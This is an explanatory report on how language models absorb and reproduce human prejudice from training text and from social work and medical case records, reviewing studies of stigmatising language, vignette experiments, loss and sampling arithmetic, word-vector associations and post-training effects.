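# How Language Models Inherit Human Bias: The Case of Social Work Records

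## What does it mean for a language model to inherit bias from case records?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write, summarise and answer questions. People wrote that text, and the patterns in it include their prejudices about women and men, racial groups, disabled people and others. Social work agencies now use language models to summarise and draft case records, the written files that help them decide who gets care and which families to investigate. A model has inherited bias when it systematically treats social groups differently because of the human text it learned from or the text someone gave it to work on.

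### Case records and their readers

A case record is the file that a social service keeps on a person or family. *Case Recording in Child Protection*, a survey of the evidence on the practice, includes the running record of information and action, the summaries, assessments, reviews and plans, and anything partner agencies add. Ofsted's *What makes an effective case record* (2019), a blog post from the inspectorate of children's services in England, lists court reports, chronologies and notes of visits. The parts of a record are rarely kept in one place, and most of the content is prose. According to Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for England's Department for Education, case notes are often so long and descriptive that important information gets lost in them.

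Social workers write most of the notes. *Recording practice and accessing records*, published by Iriss, a Scottish charity that supports social services, offers the rule of thumb that the person who makes a decision should record whatever contributed to it. Managers, social workers who have just taken over a case, and out-of-hours teams may read the file, and inspectors read samples. Service users, the people who receive social care or whom a council is assessing for it, may ask to see their own files, and some read them decades later to find out why they grew up in care.

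Many of these readers have never met the person in the file. An out-of-hours worker has little information beyond what is written down, even though Ofsted says it is a myth that its inspectors treat anything unrecorded as if it never happened. Old phrases also persist because staff cut and paste them into new documents, a habit that Ofsted criticises.

The wording of a record matters more because of how the law defines eligibility for care. In England, an adult qualifies for care and support from the council by meeting three conditions in *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015*. The needs must arise from an impairment or illness. They must leave the adult unable to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes, such as keeping clean or using the home safely. The effect on the adult's well-being must also be "significant", which the regulations don't define, as Shelter's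 *Eligibility for Care Act support* points out. "Unable" includes people who can do something alone but only in significant pain, with some danger, or far more slowly than normal.

Suppose one assessor writes that Mrs A washes and dresses herself, and another adds that doing so causes her pain and takes an hour and a half. Both accurately describe the same morning, but only the second account gives a reader grounds to assess her as unable to do these tasks. A person or machine that shortens the record can remove the details her care depends on.

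For children, the test is risk. Section 47 of the Children Act 1989, in *Part V Protection of Children*, requires a council to make enquiries when it has "reasonable cause to suspect" that a child is suffering significant harm or is likely to. That suspicion often has to rest on what other people have written, so wording that plays up blame can lead to an investigation of a family that wanted help with the heating. An adult can also lose a care package if the record plays down their need. Playing down a real danger to a child may be worse than either. Sam Rickman, whose study of London care records found gender differences in one model's summaries, says in LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) that access to care depends on perceived need.

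### What the models do

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers whenever a prediction is poor. After "the nurse took her blood", for example, the word "pressure" is a more likely continuation than "orange". With enough text and adjustment, the model can continue almost any passage fluently. In a later stage, called post-training, developers train it to follow instructions and avoid unwanted output. The basic procedure does not check whether a sentence about a particular family is true. When a model produces a paragraph about someone, it draws on the patterns it learned in training and the text a user has supplied.

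Social services use language models for three jobs, one of which is summarising old notes. North Yorkshire's council, for example, has a search tool that answers questions in ordinary English with a summary drawn from notes, reports and other documents. Research in Practice reports that the tool cut the time needed to find a safety plan from about three minutes to ten seconds.

Over half of England's councils now use language models to support their social workers, and drafting new notes is the use that has spread fastest. An AI transcription tool records a conversation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the notes or the assessment, often in a set format that *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) calls "standardised templates". These tools appeal to social workers because paperwork takes up so much of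 their week. In a survey of 350 social workers by their professional association, cited by Research in Practice, the average working week was 45 hours, with 29 spent on computer work or paperwork and 11 spent face to face with children and families.

The remaining job is to predict or recommend, such as by estimating a risk or proposing a service. Research in Practice found little trust in this use among the people it consulted, who cited poor accuracy and bias. But some note-taking tools also generate recommendations from the transcript, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*, the outline of a research project on these tools. A summary can also influence a decision through what it puts first and what it leaves out.

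### What counts as bias

Researchers have used the word "bias" loosely. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that they often failed to explain which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why. "Racial bias" could mean that a program placed African American names closer to unpleasant words, or that a filter scored tweets in African American English as more offensive than others. The first fault harms the people a text describes, and the second harms the people who wrote it. Blodgett and colleagues argue that calling something biased is a value judgement, and that whoever makes it should spell it out.

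Inherited bias, as defined above, has a descriptive part, which is a systematic difference between groups, and a causal part, which is the claim that the difference came from human text. A model has a bias if it tones down women's diagnoses across hundreds of files but leaves men's alone, whereas garbling one woman's diagnosis is only an error. Showing that the difference came from human text requires separate evidence. Neither part settles whether the difference is unfair. Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition, which *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) quotes, does include unfairness. It says that biased computer systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others.

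The word "unfairly" matters because some differences between groups are real. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) showed that a program trained on ordinary web text picks up the same associations that psychologists find in people. Some were morally neutral, such as attitudes to insects and flowers, some were prejudices about race or gender, and some were "veridical", meaning that they reflected facts such as the actual distribution of women and men across careers.

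If more of the women than the men in a council's files live alone, a model that mentions living alone more often for women is reporting accurately. The model is biased if it mentions living alone for a woman but omits it for a man whose file contains the same fact. It can also turn a true average into a prejudice by applying it to an individual. For example, mothers may do most of the childcare in most of the families on file, but a draft that names the mother as main carer is wrong if the father does that work. A count of past investigations in old records accurately shows whom the agency investigated, but it may be a poor guide to how parents behaved.

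Researchers divide the resulting harms into two kinds. Representational harm occurs when a text demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. Allocational harm occurs when resources and opportunities are shared out unfairly. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harm as often "upstream" of allocational harm, but also as capable of damaging people in its own right. Social work files, for example, have sometimes described the abuse of teenagers as a "lifestyle choice", and Ofsted warns that wording which blames victims can compound the effect of the abuse. An adult who reads that description in their own childhood file is harmed by it, whatever services they received.

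Researchers have often assumed, without measuring it, that biased portrayals of people lead to unfair allocation of resources. Of the 146 papers in the review by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive for the work, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. There is more reason than usual to expect this link in social care, because eligibility rules turn a description of need into a decision about care. Still, a social worker who knows the family may ignore a slanted summary, so a difference in wording does not show a difference in care unless someone has also examined the decisions.

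### Three routes from human prejudice to model output

All language models can inherit bias from their general training text. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked stereotyping across more than 780 saved versions of several openly available models. They gave each version pairs of sentences that differed in one loaded word, such as "lazy" or "diligent" in a sentence about Italians, and recorded which sentence the model rated more probable. In one small model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within roughly the first 7% of initial training. It was stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text, and post-training barely changed its overall level. The link with word counts is only a correlation, and the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even so, the results suggest that a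 model already has such associations when a council starts using it. Transcription tools for social work use large general-purpose models (Parker, 2026, *Scribe and prejudice*), so they inherit whatever those models learned.

An agency or its supplier may also train a general model further on the agency's own records, so that the output follows local forms and phrasing. This training works the same way as before but uses narrower text, and it would probably pass on the habits of the people who wrote the files. There is little direct evidence of this. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions work indicating that models with such extra training may reproduce links between sensitive attributes and other features of their data. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* assumes that machine-written notes reflect the biases of the human texts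 used to train the models. Both papers make these remarks in passing, and neither remark comes from a test on social work files.

The last way a model can inherit bias is from the record it is given to work on, which can happen even if it was never trained on case files. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote medical case descriptions in a neutral version and in versions with stigmatising language, meaning wording that casts doubt on the patient or blames them. In the neutral text, a man could not take his medicine consistently because he had difficulty getting to the pharmacy. A stigmatising version described him as "intermittently noncompliant" and put the word "trouble" in sceptical quotation marks. Test results and vital signs were identical across versions. All nine models tested shifted towards less intensive care when given the stigmatising versions, and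 a single stigmatising sentence was enough to change their decisions.

The experiment used invented hospital patients, so the size of the effect may not carry over to social work. It also compared two wordings rather than two groups of patients, so it did not test for group bias directly. The wording effect becomes a group bias if note writers use the doubting phrases more often about, for example, Black patients than white patients. The routes can also combine, since a model presumably reacts to "noncompliant" because of how people used the word in its training text.

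We cannot tell from a biased output alone which route produced it, or whether human prejudice was involved at all. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave two models reports of what other people had done, in situations where the behaviour clearly showed nothing about those people's preferences. The models still leaned towards the reported choice, inferring a preference that the people need not have held. These biases were economic and did not concern race or gender, but a skewed summary may likewise come from a model clumsily copying a pattern, even if nobody who wrote the source text was prejudiced.

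In an invented case, a social worker visits the mother of an eight-month-old and writes: "Mum claims she missed the clinic because the bus didn't come. Flat cold. Baby clean, fed and settled." Four months later the worker leaves, and the council's software summarises the file for the handover: "Mother has a history of non-engagement with health services. Concerns about home conditions." A manager with thirty handovers to get through reads those two sentences and opens enquiries under section 47, when a new appointment and some help with the heating might have been enough.

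The worker's word "claims" had already cast doubt on the mother. The summary then turned one missed appointment into a history and left out the bus and the well-fed baby. It contains no obvious error, such as a wrong name, that would prompt the manager to check the original note. Parker similarly points out that a social worker may find persistent gender bias in summaries harder to spot than content that is plainly false.

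The source of the slant is unknown. The word "claims" may have prompted it. "Non-engagement" may be a stock phrase in the old files on which the supplier trained the model, or the model may have learned to associate mothers in cold flats with neglect from its general training text. It is also uncertain whether the model treats mothers differently from anyone else. Testing this would require changing "Mum" to "Dad" in many notes and comparing the new summaries with the originals. If the summaries described fathers just as negatively, the next step would be to change the word "claims".

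## What prejudices do human-written records contain?

The slant in the invented case of the missed clinic appointment began when a social worker chose the word "claims". Researchers have studied whether social workers doubt or blame some groups more than others by counting words in real files and by asking workers to judge written cases that differ only in the family's race, class or gender.

### Child welfare casenotes

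In *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022) present what they describe as the first computational study of casenotes, the entries that American child welfare workers write after each call, visit or hearing. They analysed 9,719 entries on 310 families from a Midwestern agency, written mostly by a team that tries to reunite parents with their children. Software sorted the text into 17 topics by which words tended to occur together. Many of the topics were errands, such as arranging visits, driving children to school, drawing up medication schedules and finding somewhere to live. Others covered how parents behaved on supervised visits and whether the home was clean.

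Open hostility was rare. A program that scores emotional tone rated about 87% of sentences as neutral, 10% as positive and 3.5% as negative. The program was a crude way to find prejudice, though, because a neutral sentence can still do harm. In one entry, a worker calls a mother several times to schedule a visit. The mother says she has to get off the phone and will call back, and later she doesn't answer. Each sentence is neutral in tone, but together they suggest a mother who avoids contact, and the worker doesn't record where she was or what she was doing.

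The verbs in a note can also misrepresent who is in charge. Saxena and colleagues used them to score each person's power over the others, so a mother who "refused" to speak to a worker counted as having power over that worker. The agency's staff scored lowest, even though their reports go to the court that decides whether the children come home. The researchers accept that their method cannot detect this kind of power.

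The team then examined a larger set of 12,391 entries on 462 families to see how "risk" gets into the notes. In one case from *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023), a parent complained of rodents and a landlord who was slow to act. The worker called the landlord, which helped, and then carried out a home safety assessment, which put the infestation permanently on the parent's file. In another case, a couple missed visits with their son because they were looking for stable housing, and the worker was mainly concerned with getting the paperwork for the services they were attending. Workers also noted temporary problems, such as a child being bullied at school, that posed no lasting danger at home. Any later count of risk mentions in these files will include all of these entries.

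Refusing a service can also count against a parent. Saxena and colleagues point out that workers may record the parent as uncooperative, and that at least one risk assessment uses cooperation with the agency to predict harm. Another entry describes a worker telling a family not to speak Spanish during a visit without an interpreter. The worker needed to follow the conversation, but such a rule can cause friction that the worker then records, and English-speaking families never face it.

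These may be among the most sympathetic child welfare records. The researchers chose the reunification team's notes because that team knew the families well. They left out investigators' notes, which contained first impressions and "perceived" risks. In 2022 they hoped that casenotes could support fairer tools than numerical risk scores, but in 2023 they warned against feeding such notes to software that predicts maltreatment.

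Neither study compared families by race or class, so they show how a slant can enter a file but not which groups it affects. Other researchers have compiled word statistics from 3.1 million child protection notes as part of a study of how models treat racial groups. The nearest detailed evidence on how professionals describe different groups comes from hospitals.

### Negative wording in medical records

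In doctors' notes, as in casenotes, a professional describes a person, often including whether they cooperated, for colleagues who may never have met them. American hospitals also record each patient's race, so researchers can compare descriptions of patients by race on a large scale.

Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre for fifteen descriptors, including "refuse", "agitated" and "noncompliant". The meaning of such words depends on context ("compliant" can be praise, and a "non-compliant balloon" is a piece of equipment), so the team labelled 6,818 sentences by hand and trained a program to pick out the negative uses. About 8% of patients had at least one negative descriptor in their notes. After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, other illnesses and several further factors, Black patients'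 odds of having one were 2.54 times those of white patients (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24).

Odds differ from probabilities. If 5 in every 100 notes on white patients contained a negative descriptor, an odds ratio of 2.54 would mean about 12 in every 100 for otherwise similar Black patients. The racial gap remained when Sun and colleagues left out patients with delirium, substance use or mental health diagnoses. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, also had 2.66 times the odds of a negative descriptor compared with privately insured patients, and unmarried patients had about twice the odds of married ones.

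A second study found a smaller gap. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) checked 48,651 admission notes from another academic hospital for words that professional guidelines advise against. About 2.5% of the notes contained stigmatising language. The rate was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.18), a relative increase of about 27%. Among patients with diabetes, the gap was 2.1 percentage points.

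Two checks make the result more convincing. Differences between individual clinicians explained almost none of the variation, so a few prejudiced clinicians were not responsible for the gap. When the researchers searched instead for the neutral terms that the guidelines recommend, they found no racial pattern, which suggests that the gap did not arise merely because clinicians discussed these subjects more often in notes on Black patients. However, the method matched words without accounting for context, and the researchers had no data on patients' income or class.

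Totals from such studies are hard to compare. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* analysed the records of 18,646 women giving birth and found at least one category of stigmatising language in the notes of 49% of them. That is about twenty times the figure from Himmelstein and colleagues, but the study counts patients rather than single notes and uses different categories. Differences between groups within one hospital are more informative than the overall rates.

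In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes on 1.5 million patients for language that casts doubt on what a patient reports. Their search terms included "claims", "insists", "adamant", "drug seeking" and "poor historian", the medical phrase for someone who gives an unreliable account of their own illness. Fewer than 1% of notes contained any such language. The adjusted odds of it appearing were 1.29 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and the odds of a compliment such as "good historian" were 18% lower for Black patients.

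Their results show that doctors' doubt varied among minority groups. Notes on Asian patients contained less doubt than notes on white patients. The overall odds of a note expressing doubt were the same for Hispanic patients as for white patients, but doctors questioned Hispanic patients' honesty less often and their ability to give an accurate history more often. "Drug seeking" and similar terms appeared less often in notes on Black patients than in notes on everyone else.

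Negative words in records may also be linked to something correlated with race. Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain, for which doctors often prescribe opioids, and in the United States most people who have it are Black. Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, found that the odds of a negative descriptor were about two and a half times as high for these patients as for other Black patients, but similar to those for patients with opioid use disorder. They suggest that the bias may have more to do with opioids than with race.

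None of these studies has an independent account of what happened in the consulting room, so if a note says that a patient refused a drug, the patient may well have refused it. Sun and colleagues add that patients can refuse for reasons outside their control, such as cost or a well-founded distrust of doctors, and that calling them "noncompliant" still blames them for refusing. Hospital staff also reuse old wording. In earlier research that Sun and colleagues cite, clinicians had typed only 18% of the text in progress notes and had imported most of the rest from older documents.

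### The same case with a different family

Experiments avoid the problem of the missing account by using invented cases. Researchers write a short case, change the family's race or class, and randomly assign the versions to different workers. If the ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the change must have caused the difference. *How does race influence judgments about parenting?* contrasts this method with reviews of real decisions, which are closer to practice but can never compare two families that match exactly.

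The largest experiment here found no overall bias. In *The role of the family's ethnicity and correlates*, Kopasz, Bartus and Husz (2024) gave 600 Hungarian child welfare workers cases about an eight-year-old who kept missing school. Some versions said that both parents were Roma, Europe's largest ethnic minority, and the others did not mention ethnicity. Workers rated the risk as high or very high in 58% of the Roma cases and 57% of the others. The mother's education, the parents' employment and the housing conditions made no significant difference either.

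Kopasz and colleagues did find a subtler effect. When ethnicity went unmentioned, workers saw less risk if the mother agreed to cooperate and more if the father had slapped the child. Both facts affected their judgment much less when the family was Roma. The researchers conclude that workers see Roma families as too much alike, which could lead them to overestimate the danger in one home and underestimate it in another. This evidence is weaker than that for the main result, because the researchers tested a series of combinations of ethnicity with other facts, and these two only just passed the usual threshold for significance.

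Other experiments have found mostly modest differences. In *Ethnic inequalities in child welfare*, Keddell and Hyslop (2019) showed 67 New Zealand practitioners the same family described as either Māori or white. Those who read the Māori version saw more risk, by about half a standard deviation at the stage with the widest gap, but with so few participants the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). *Exploring Anti-Black Racism and Classism in Child Welfare Worker Decision-Making* (Beltrano, 2026) found that workers in Canada were about three times as likely to recommend a safety plan when the case described a Black mother on a low income as when it left out both facts. The sample was small, and because the second version omitted both race and income, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

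The effect of a parent's race can depend on the parent's gender. *Racial/Ethnic and Gender Disparities in Child Protection Decision-Making* (Middel, Lopez Lopez and colleagues, 2023) tested 258 trainees and current staff in Colorado with a case in which the parent responsible was a white, Black or Latino mother or father. Trainees were more willing to support a supervision order for a Black mother, a Latino parent of either sex or a white father than for a white mother. Current staff saw more future risk from Black mothers and Latino parents than from white mothers. The study found neither difference for Black fathers, which simple racial prejudice would not predict.

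Prejudice may affect judgments most when the facts are unclear. The Chronicle of Social Change describes an Israeli experiment by Enosh and Bayer-Topilsky, who adapted cases from real welfare files and gave them to 105 caseworkers. According to Kopasz and colleagues, ethnicity affected the workers' risk assessments only when the level of danger was ambiguous, but poorer families received higher risk ratings throughout. Their review also lists experiments in Canada, Spain and a group of four European countries that found no ethnic effect. These results don't support a single estimate of bias for every country or group.

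People who know researchers are watching may also take more care than they would at the end of a long shift. The participants in these experiments judged a case that somebody else had written. A worker who rates two families equally might still describe them in different words, and an experiment that collects only ratings would not detect that difference.

### Unequal need and unequal treatment

Some groups are heavily overrepresented in child protection files. Kopasz and colleagues cite research showing this for Black families in the United States at every stage from the first report to foster care, for Aboriginal children in Canada, for Black African and Black Caribbean children in care in the United Kingdom, and for Roma children in many European countries. In Ontario, agencies were 41% more likely to investigate Black children than white children.

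Researchers explain the disproportion in two main ways. One, which Kopasz and colleagues call the "risk model", is that maltreatment really is more common in some groups, chiefly because more of their families face poverty and the troubles that come with it. The other, the "bias model", is that professionals treat the groups differently. Teachers, doctors and police officers make many of the reports, and if they report Black families more readily, those families will be overrepresented in the agency's files even if its own social workers are fair.

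The best evidence for the risk model comes from comparing families at similar levels of poverty. In the American studies that Kopasz and colleagues cite, the overrepresentation of Black children shrinks considerably or disappears in such comparisons, and British research has found a similar pattern. These findings seriously challenge the use of raw figures as a measure of racism, but they do not settle the matter, because poverty can itself attract unfair treatment. Beltrano notes that when a family runs out of food, someone may refer it to child welfare as a case of neglect. If officials mistake hardship for bad parenting, adjusting for poverty will make that mistake look like a difference in need.

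In a study of real decisions in Texas, the apparent effect of race depended on which other factors the researchers adjusted for. Dettlaff, Rivaux and colleagues (2011), in *Disentangling substantiation*, examined what leads caseworkers to confirm an allegation of abuse or neglect. After they adjusted for family income, race was not a significant factor, according to Youth Today's summary (2011). When they also adjusted for the caseworkers' ratings of each family's risk, race became a stronger factor again. This may mean that caseworkers confirmed allegations against Black families at lower levels of perceived risk than against white families. But the same caseworkers made the risk ratings, which may also be biased.

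The size of the disparity in the medical studies also depends on what the researchers adjust for. In the notes that Beach and colleagues studied, the odds of doubting language were 1.55 times as high for Black patients as for white patients before any adjustment. The figure fell to 1.46 when they adjusted for age, gender, insurance and use of an interpreter, and to 1.29 when they also adjusted for the hospital department, the type of clinician, and diagnoses of addiction or severe mental illness. The lowest figure is the best guide to whether clinicians write differently about similar patients, provided that the diagnoses themselves are free of bias. Sun and colleagues published both adjusted and unadjusted results because they feared that adjusting for things that inequality has already affected, such as insurance, would hide part of the disparity.

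The unadjusted gap matters more for a language model, because the notes it learns from have not been adjusted for poverty, diagnosis or hospital department. The model could learn to associate Black patients with doubt even if every doctor had been fair, since the groups differ in other ways.

### What the record leaves out

Parents rarely write in their own files. A worker usually paraphrases their views, as in "Ms B stated that", and decides which of their statements to keep. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that casenotes lack families' first-hand accounts, which is partly why they chose notes written by a team with broadly the same goal as the parents. They consider their analysis of power unsuitable for investigators' notes because investigators have more control over what goes into the file.

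Research cited by Saxena and colleagues suggests that inexperienced workers sometimes also leave their own mistakes out of the notes to protect themselves. In one case, a worker who felt uneasy about supervising a joint visit by parents with a history of domestic violence used an unfinished assessment as grounds to keep the father out. This became known only because a colleague from another team recorded it. Workers also differ in how much detail they record. Some describe a child's mood on every car journey while others note only the pick-up time, so a short file may reflect a calm family or a hurried worker.

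Records sometimes omit race where it matters. Community Care's *Racial bias greatly affects child protection practice, say social workers* reports on an official English study of cases in which Black, Asian and mixed-heritage children had died or suffered serious harm. Practitioners had often failed to recognise or properly explore the child's race and ethnicity, and the local reviews of these cases were "silent" about racial bias in professional decisions. The New Zealand practitioners in Keddell and Hyslop's experiment similarly did not treat the wider disadvantages linked to ethnicity as a cause of the family's problems. Leaving race out of a file can prevent a stereotype, but it can also remove the explanation for a family's difficulties, making them look like personal failings.

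The largest omission is families who have no file. Case records describe people who were reported or who asked for help, and the longer an agency stays involved, the more it writes. Saxena and colleagues add that some US states have sent all parents to the same classes and evaluations whether or not they needed them, and each service produced more data. A model trained only on such records would learn from many poor families at their worst moments and from hardly any wealthier families with the same troubles, who paid for a private therapist and never met a social worker.

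## How does a model pick up and reproduce prejudice from text?

Training adjusts a language model to make its predictions fit the text as closely as possible. If social workers described mothers and fathers differently in case records, the model fits those records more closely by reproducing the difference. Nothing in the records marks which phrases came from prejudice, and the training procedure has no way to single them out.

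### Fitting the frequencies in the text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over the whole text. The resulting score is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log q(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

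Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, $q$ is the model's probability for it given the earlier tokens, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A lower value is better. A token that the model gave a probability of 100% adds nothing to the sum, one at 50% adds 0.69, and one at 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most.

Now suppose that the same opening words occur many times with different continuations. If continuation $w$ follows in a share $p(w)$ of cases, the average loss at that point is

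$$-\sum_{w} p(w)\log q(w)$$

which is lowest when $q(w)$ equals $p(w)$ for every continuation. The best possible model is therefore the one whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

A hypothetical agency has notes on 200 missed appointments, 100 by mothers and 100 by fathers, in otherwise identical circumstances. Workers wrote "failed to engage" about 30 of the mothers and 10 of the fathers, and "missed the appointment" about everyone else. For simplicity, this example treats each phrase as one token.

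Suppose the model starts out giving "failed to engage" a probability of 20% for both parents. Each time the phrase appears in a note, training pushes its score up in proportion to 1 minus its probability, here 0.8. Each time the other phrase appears, training pushes the score down in proportion to its probability, here 0.2. For mothers, the 30 upward pushes add up to 24 and the 70 downward pushes to 14, so the probability rises. It settles at 30%, where the pushes in each direction add up to 21. For fathers, the probability falls to 10%.

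The even-handed model at the start has an average loss of 0.500 over the 200 notes, while the model that copies the gap has a loss of 0.468. Because this stage of training only minimizes loss, it pushes the model to copy the gap rather than treat the two parents alike.

The arithmetic would be the same if the gap reflected something real that the workers had left out of their notes. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, argue from this that an algorithm alone cannot remove prejudice. In their view, prejudice is a regularity like any other, and people can recognise it only by the harm it does.

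Most openings occur only once, so real models have to generalise from similar passages rather than keep a separate tally for each opening. An association learned from records of mothers who missed clinic appointments may therefore carry over to a mother who missed a school meeting. Other details can outweigh the association. If workers rarely wrote "failed to engage" after mentioning a cancelled bus, the model can learn that too, and the parent's gender will then matter less. A group marker should have the most influence when the text contains little else that helps the model predict the next words.

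Factors besides the training text also influence a model's bias. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 273 papers, cites evidence that a model's size, its training objective and the way it splits words into tokens all affect its social bias. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison of 200 programs that score emotional tone. The teams that built them had all received the same training data, yet the programs differed in how much race and gender bias they showed. Some teams may have added their own data, so the cause is hard to isolate.

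### How word selection widens a preference

A trained model gives each possible next word a probability, and a separate step uses these probabilities to pick one. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls that step by raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. Lower temperatures favour the more likely words, and developers often choose them when they want consistent output.

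Suppose the model gives one word a 60% probability and its alternative 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares both numbers, giving 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69% and 31%. If the program always picks the most likely word, the split becomes 100% to 0%, so a mild preference becomes a rule without any change to the model.

A small gap between groups can widen in the same way. If "failed to engage" has a probability of 55% for mothers and 45% for fathers, a program that always picks the most likely phrase will use it for every mother and no father. Selection can also hide a gap. In the agency's notes, the phrase was used for only 30% of mothers and 10% of fathers, so the same program would never use it. At a temperature of 0.5, it would appear for about 16% of mothers and 1% of fathers. The difference in percentage points shrinks, but the ratio between the groups grows from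 three to about thirteen. Testing a drafting tool at one temperature may therefore reveal little about how it behaves at another.

Each word the program picks becomes part of the text the model continues. Once a draft contains "failed to engage", phrases that tend to follow it, such as "despite repeated attempts", become more likely, so one early choice can slant a whole paragraph.

Researchers have observed trained systems amplifying the bias in their data, though the example comes from images. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites a 2017 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found more gender bias in the output of programs that label pictures than in the pictures and labels used to train them.

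### Associations in word vectors

The classic evidence that software picks up prejudice from ordinary text predates today's chatbots. It comes from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words based on the other words that appear near them. Caliskan and colleagues studied associations in web text using an existing set of vectors built from 840 billion tokens. The set covered 2.2 million different tokens, each represented by about 300 numbers derived from counts of the other words that appeared within a ten-word window.

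Two words that occur in similar surroundings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between them measures this similarity, and is higher for words that are more alike. Caliskan and colleagues scored a word $w$ by comparing its average similarity to two sets of words, $A$ and $B$:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

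If $A$ contains career words such as "salary" and $B$ contains family words such as "wedding", a positive score means that a name sits closer to careers. To compare men's names, $X$, with women's names, $Y$, the researchers took the difference between the average scores and divided it by the standard deviation over all the names:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

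The highest possible value of $d$ is 2. Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words, with a $d$ of 1.81. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, at 1.41, and young people's names were closer to pleasant words than old people's names were, at 1.21. The harmless association of flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness scored 1.50, so by this measure the prejudices were about as strong as that association.

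In the word vectors, the closeness of 50 occupation names to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. A program that uses these vectors therefore gets facts and prejudices from the same source and in the same form.

The word lists came from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every result they tried from that test, but they warn against comparing the sizes of the effects because their "subjects" are words, not people. They also had to drop some African American names that were too rare in the web text. The vectors show what a program can absorb from text, but other experiments are needed to find out what a language model does with it.

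### What post-training changes

After its initial training, a language model continues text according to patterns in its training data. Post-training then trains it toward a different objective. In a common version, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model to produce output that the reward model scores highly. An insult that is common on the web can become very unlikely in the model's output if raters consistently reject it.

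Post-training does suppress some prejudice. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training produced completions that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did. Post-training made little difference in the small open models that Yahia and colleagues tracked, so the benefit evidently depends on the model and on what researchers measure.

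Raters can only penalise prejudice they recognise, and they have prejudices too. Field and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive when they knew the writer's likely dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research finding that reward models often score text in this dialect lower than text in standard English. It also reports that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections, partly because data-cleaning filters remove a disproportionate amount of it.

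In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues also used dialect to show that a model can describe a group favorably and still treat it badly. According to the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, they gave twelve models tweets in African American English and in standard English and asked what the writer was like, without ever mentioning race. In one setting, the tweets formed 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, so that "I be so happy" in one tweet became "I am so happy" in the other.

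When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with the words "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". It most strongly associated writers of African American English with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

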